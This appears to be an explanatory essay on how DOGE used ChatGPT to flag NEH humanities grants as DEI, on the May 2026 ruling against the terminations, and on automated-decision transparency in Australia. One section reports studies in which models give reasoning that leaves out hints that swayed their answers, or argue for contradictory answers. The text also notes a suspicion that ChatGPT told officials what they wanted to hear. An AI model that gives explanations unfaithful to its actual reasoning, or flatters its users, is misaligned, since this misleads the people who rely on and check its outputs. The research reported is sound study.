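Chad Markey could not find out what software the hospitals had used or what it had shown their staff. The scholars and institutions that lost more than 1,400 American humanities grants in April 2025 learned how officials had chosen which grants to cancel, but only after they sued and a court ordered the government to hand over its records.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965. Panels of specialists, the agency's staff and a national council normally assess each application before the chair decides. The agency rarely terminated grants. One official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only a couple of terminations, both because the recipients had broken the terms.

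In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for what he called gender ideology. In March two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending, came to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) to review its grants. Neither had worked in government or grant administration before that year.

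### From a question to a cancelled grant

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the review from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The agency's staff had already rated the grants awarded under President Biden by their connection to DEI and related subjects, as high, medium, low or "N/A". Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, had separately searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

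Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation. The descriptions fill 1,162 rows of a spreadsheet. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

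ChatGPT often classified grants as DEI when their descriptions mentioned history, culture or identity. It gave that label to an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) gives the example of a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana. ChatGPT flagged the documentary because it "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

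Fox combined these answers with the staff's ratings in lists that gave a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale" for each grant. The lists went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. On 1 April McDonald asked DOGE to spare every grant whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

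Fox sent most of the termination notices, under McDonald's name, on 2 April, three weeks after his first meeting with the agency's leaders. One version cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a recipient could not have known there was a rationale to dispute.

ChatGPT's answers probably changed fewer outcomes than this sequence suggests. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40, so it cancelled some 97% of the total. McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled because of the DEI label, which leaves about 400 cancelled for other reasons. Ascher therefore overstates the chatbot's role when he calls its outputs the basis for more than 1,400 terminations. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could stay on the list to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT was decisive, but most grants that got a no were cancelled too.

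Fox said he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. He seems to have wanted reasons for cancelling grants more than advice on whether to cancel them. This differs from the over-reliance researchers have measured in experiments.

### The ruling of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant recipients without a trial. She held that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress had given that authority to the NEH's chair. She also held that the terminations violated the Constitution in two ways.

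The first violation was of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH grants support the recipients' own work, and the government can't withdraw money from private speech because it dislikes the viewpoint, although it may choose its own message and Congress may limit what a programme pays for. McMahon treated DEI as a viewpoint and concluded that the only purpose of the question in Fox's prompt was to find grants that expressed it.

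The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court allowed restrictions on abortion-related speech in federally funded family-planning projects. McMahon replied that Congress had written those restrictions into law, whereas the law governing the NEH directs the agency to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture.

The terminations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes McMahon's finding that DOGE "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. One piece of evidence was Fox's testimony that a film on the slave labour of Jewish women during the Holocaust was related to DEI because it focused on Jewish cultures and on the voices of women in them. His keywords also supported this finding. The legal advocacy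 group Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* notes that DOGE searched for words such as "BIPOC" and "homosexual" but not for "white" or "heterosexual".

The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Fox, it said, had used the chatbot only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon gave two reasons for attributing the classifications to the officials:

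- DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and set the criterion.
- DOGE adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the AI that wrote them.

Human review is a common remedy for errors in automated decisions, but careful checking by Fox would have removed only the second reason. If he had read every answer and thrown out the absurd ones, he would still have been selecting grants by an unlawful criterion. McMahon says it did not matter whether the labels were coherent, so even a classifier that identified DEI projects perfectly would have led to the same ruling.

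The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the government must rescind its termination letters but does not have to pay the money immediately. The ruling may not be final, because the case is before the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center.

### A classifier without a right answer

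COMPAS and Epic's sepsis model were built to predict events that someone later records, such as an arrest or a diagnosis. Outsiders can use those records, despite their faults, to count errors. They could not check Fox's classifier this way because nobody had written down what DEI meant. Without a list of correct answers, they could not calculate a false positive rate. When lawyers showed McDonald some of the rationales, he said they did not identify any DEI component, but Fox could have answered that the grants still related to DEI "at all".

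The words "at all" in the prompt worked like a very low threshold. An analyst who lowers the threshold of a risk score can see at once how many more people it flags, but to learn the effect of changing "at all" to "mainly", the analyst has to run both prompts and compare the answers.

Testing the prompt would not have been difficult. Suppose Fox had written a definition of DEI, specialists had found that 40 of 200 descriptions met it, and ChatGPT had answered yes for 38 of those 40 and for 80 of the other 160. Its sensitivity would be 95%, but its positive predictive value would be 38/118, or about 32%, so about two thirds of its yes answers would be wrong. A hospital needs external validation before it trusts a sepsis model built elsewhere, and an official who uses a general-purpose chatbot for a new task likewise needs evidence from that task, because the chatbot's performance on other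 tasks is not enough.

Prompting also makes it easy to create a new classifier. Amsterdam worked on Smart Check for about four years, which gave its critics time to object. Fox needed only an account and a question, so there was no purchase or training stage at which someone might have asked what the tool was for. The head of the agency did not know that it existed.

Fox saved little time by using ChatGPT. Two people splitting the 1,162 descriptions could have read them all in about ten hours at a minute per description, though they still would have known nothing about the underlying applications.

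### A reason written after the answer

Unlike COMPAS, which gives a score without a reason, ChatGPT gave a fluent reason for each grant's classification. Such a reason can make a classification look carefully considered even if the reason played no part in producing it.

A language model writes its text in small pieces, each of which depends on the text before it. Fox's prompt required the yes or no to come first, so the visible explanation was post hoc and could not have influenced the answer. Once the reply starts with "Yes", a sentence that links the grant to DEI is a likely continuation, whatever caused the yes. Some models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, but the user still sees only a sentence written after the answer.

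Fox could have asked for the reasoning first and the answer last. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. Hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A and an answer hidden in the question's technical data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

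When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the cause.

Planted hints are artificial, and models may behave better without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. Models were asked whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Both answers cannot be yes, but some models systematically said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.49% for a larger ChatGPT model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

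These figures are much lower than the hint study's, partly because the test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. The test's questions also had factual answers, whereas with a question like whether a grant "relates at all to DEI", either answer is much easier to justify. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the exact rates may differ for newer ones.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests what Fox and Cavanaugh wanted and supplied rationales to satisfy them. Language models tend to agree with their users, but nobody tested whether that happened here. If Fox started a new conversation for each description, the model would normally have had no access to the earlier requests. The words "at all" and the missing definition alone could explain many of the odd answers.

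A researcher could test ChatGPT's classifications without relying on the explanations it generates. She could ask it whether each project is unrelated to DEI and count how often the answer contradicts the original classification. Or she could change one detail in a project description, such as replacing Jewish writers with Lutheran ones, and check whether the answer changes from yes to no.

### What the court could decide without understanding ChatGPT

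McMahon did not need such tests because the prompt contained the criterion, the lists showed that DOGE had adopted the answers, and Fox defended some of them under oath. The officials had adopted ChatGPT's sentence about Roman law as their own reason, so it did not matter whether that sentence reflected how ChatGPT had reached its "yes". This supports Kroll's argument that people can hold an organisation to account for a system without understanding its weights. Ascher adds that such open written evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

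The grant recipients struggled to get that evidence. The government first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision. All of them came from the NEH, and none mentioned ChatGPT or the criteria for choosing grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and she later found that it had misrepresented the first set as complete.

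Two of the three grounds on which the recipients won depended on records that the government had left out. When McMahon issued a temporary order in 2025, before the disclosure, she thought the free speech claim was likely to succeed, but did not yet think so of the claim that DOGE had acted without authority. The recipients added their equal protection claim only after they had seen the records.

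The records were so useful because the fault lay in the question officials had asked. Suppose they had instead asked ChatGPT to rate each project's scholarly merit from 1 to 10, and it had given lower ratings to projects about minorities. The prompt would have looked neutral, and each low rating would have come with a plausible reason, such as a narrow topic or a small audience. A judge could have read them all without finding anything wrong.

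To detect that kind of bias, someone would have to compare ratings across subjects, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness across racial groups, or rerun the prompt on altered descriptions. Besides the prompts and outputs, the file would need to include the exact model version, settings and date, because companies keep changing the models behind their chatbots and the same prompt may get a different answer a month later.

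Ascher thinks agencies can keep using language models to help officials review research, set out competing views and find weaknesses in draft rules, as long as officials can meaningfully check the results. He says a model may be unsuitable for a task if checking its output is impracticable. Fox's use of ChatGPT could have met this condition, since a person can compare a one-line rationale with a short description in seconds, but the government had no evidence that he did so.

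### When agencies disclose nothing

The grant recipients knew they had lost funding, and national associations with lawyers sued on their behalf. But someone who is refused a benefit may not know that a computer was involved.

Australia's Information Commissioner measured how much 23 federal agencies reveal about this by examining their websites and published statements in October 2025. The law authorises all 23 to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* summarises the review.

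| What the agency's published information contained | Agencies |
|---|---|
| A statement that it uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| A mention of automated decision-making, without saying whether it uses it | 9 |
| No mention | 10 |

The four agencies that disclosed their use included the tax office and Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits. No agency had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

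Of the 23 agencies with the power to automate decisions, four (17%) disclosed doing so. The share of actual users that disclosed it may be higher, because some agencies may not use the power. The reviewers found outside evidence of use at two more agencies. The share is therefore between 17%, if all 23 automate decisions, and two thirds, if only those six do. The public can't tell where in that range the true share lies. The review also counted everything from simple calculators to machine learning, so it does not show how many agencies use chatbots.

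General assurances can also mislead. One agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement may still be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but a person charged the wrong fee would learn nothing from it.

Australians have reason to care about simple programs because of the Robodebt scheme, in which the government averaged welfare recipients' annual income over the whole year and demanded repayments based on the result. Someone who earned $13,000 in six months of work and honestly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, even when she had no job. A royal commission found in 2023 that this use of averaging did not comply with social security law.

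The Commissioner wants agencies to publish a list of the decisions they automate, the type of system they use for each, the law that allows it and the principles they follow. From December 2026, Australian privacy law will also require organisations to describe in their privacy policies their use of computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people.

Such notices would tell people that there is something to ask about, which the NEH's termination letters did not. But they would probably have missed Fox's prompt, because an agency can't publish what its head does not know. A rule that staff must save in the official file every prompt and answer used in a decision would not depend on the head's knowledge. If Fox had followed such a rule and the government had handed over the file, the court in New York would also have had its evidence at the start.
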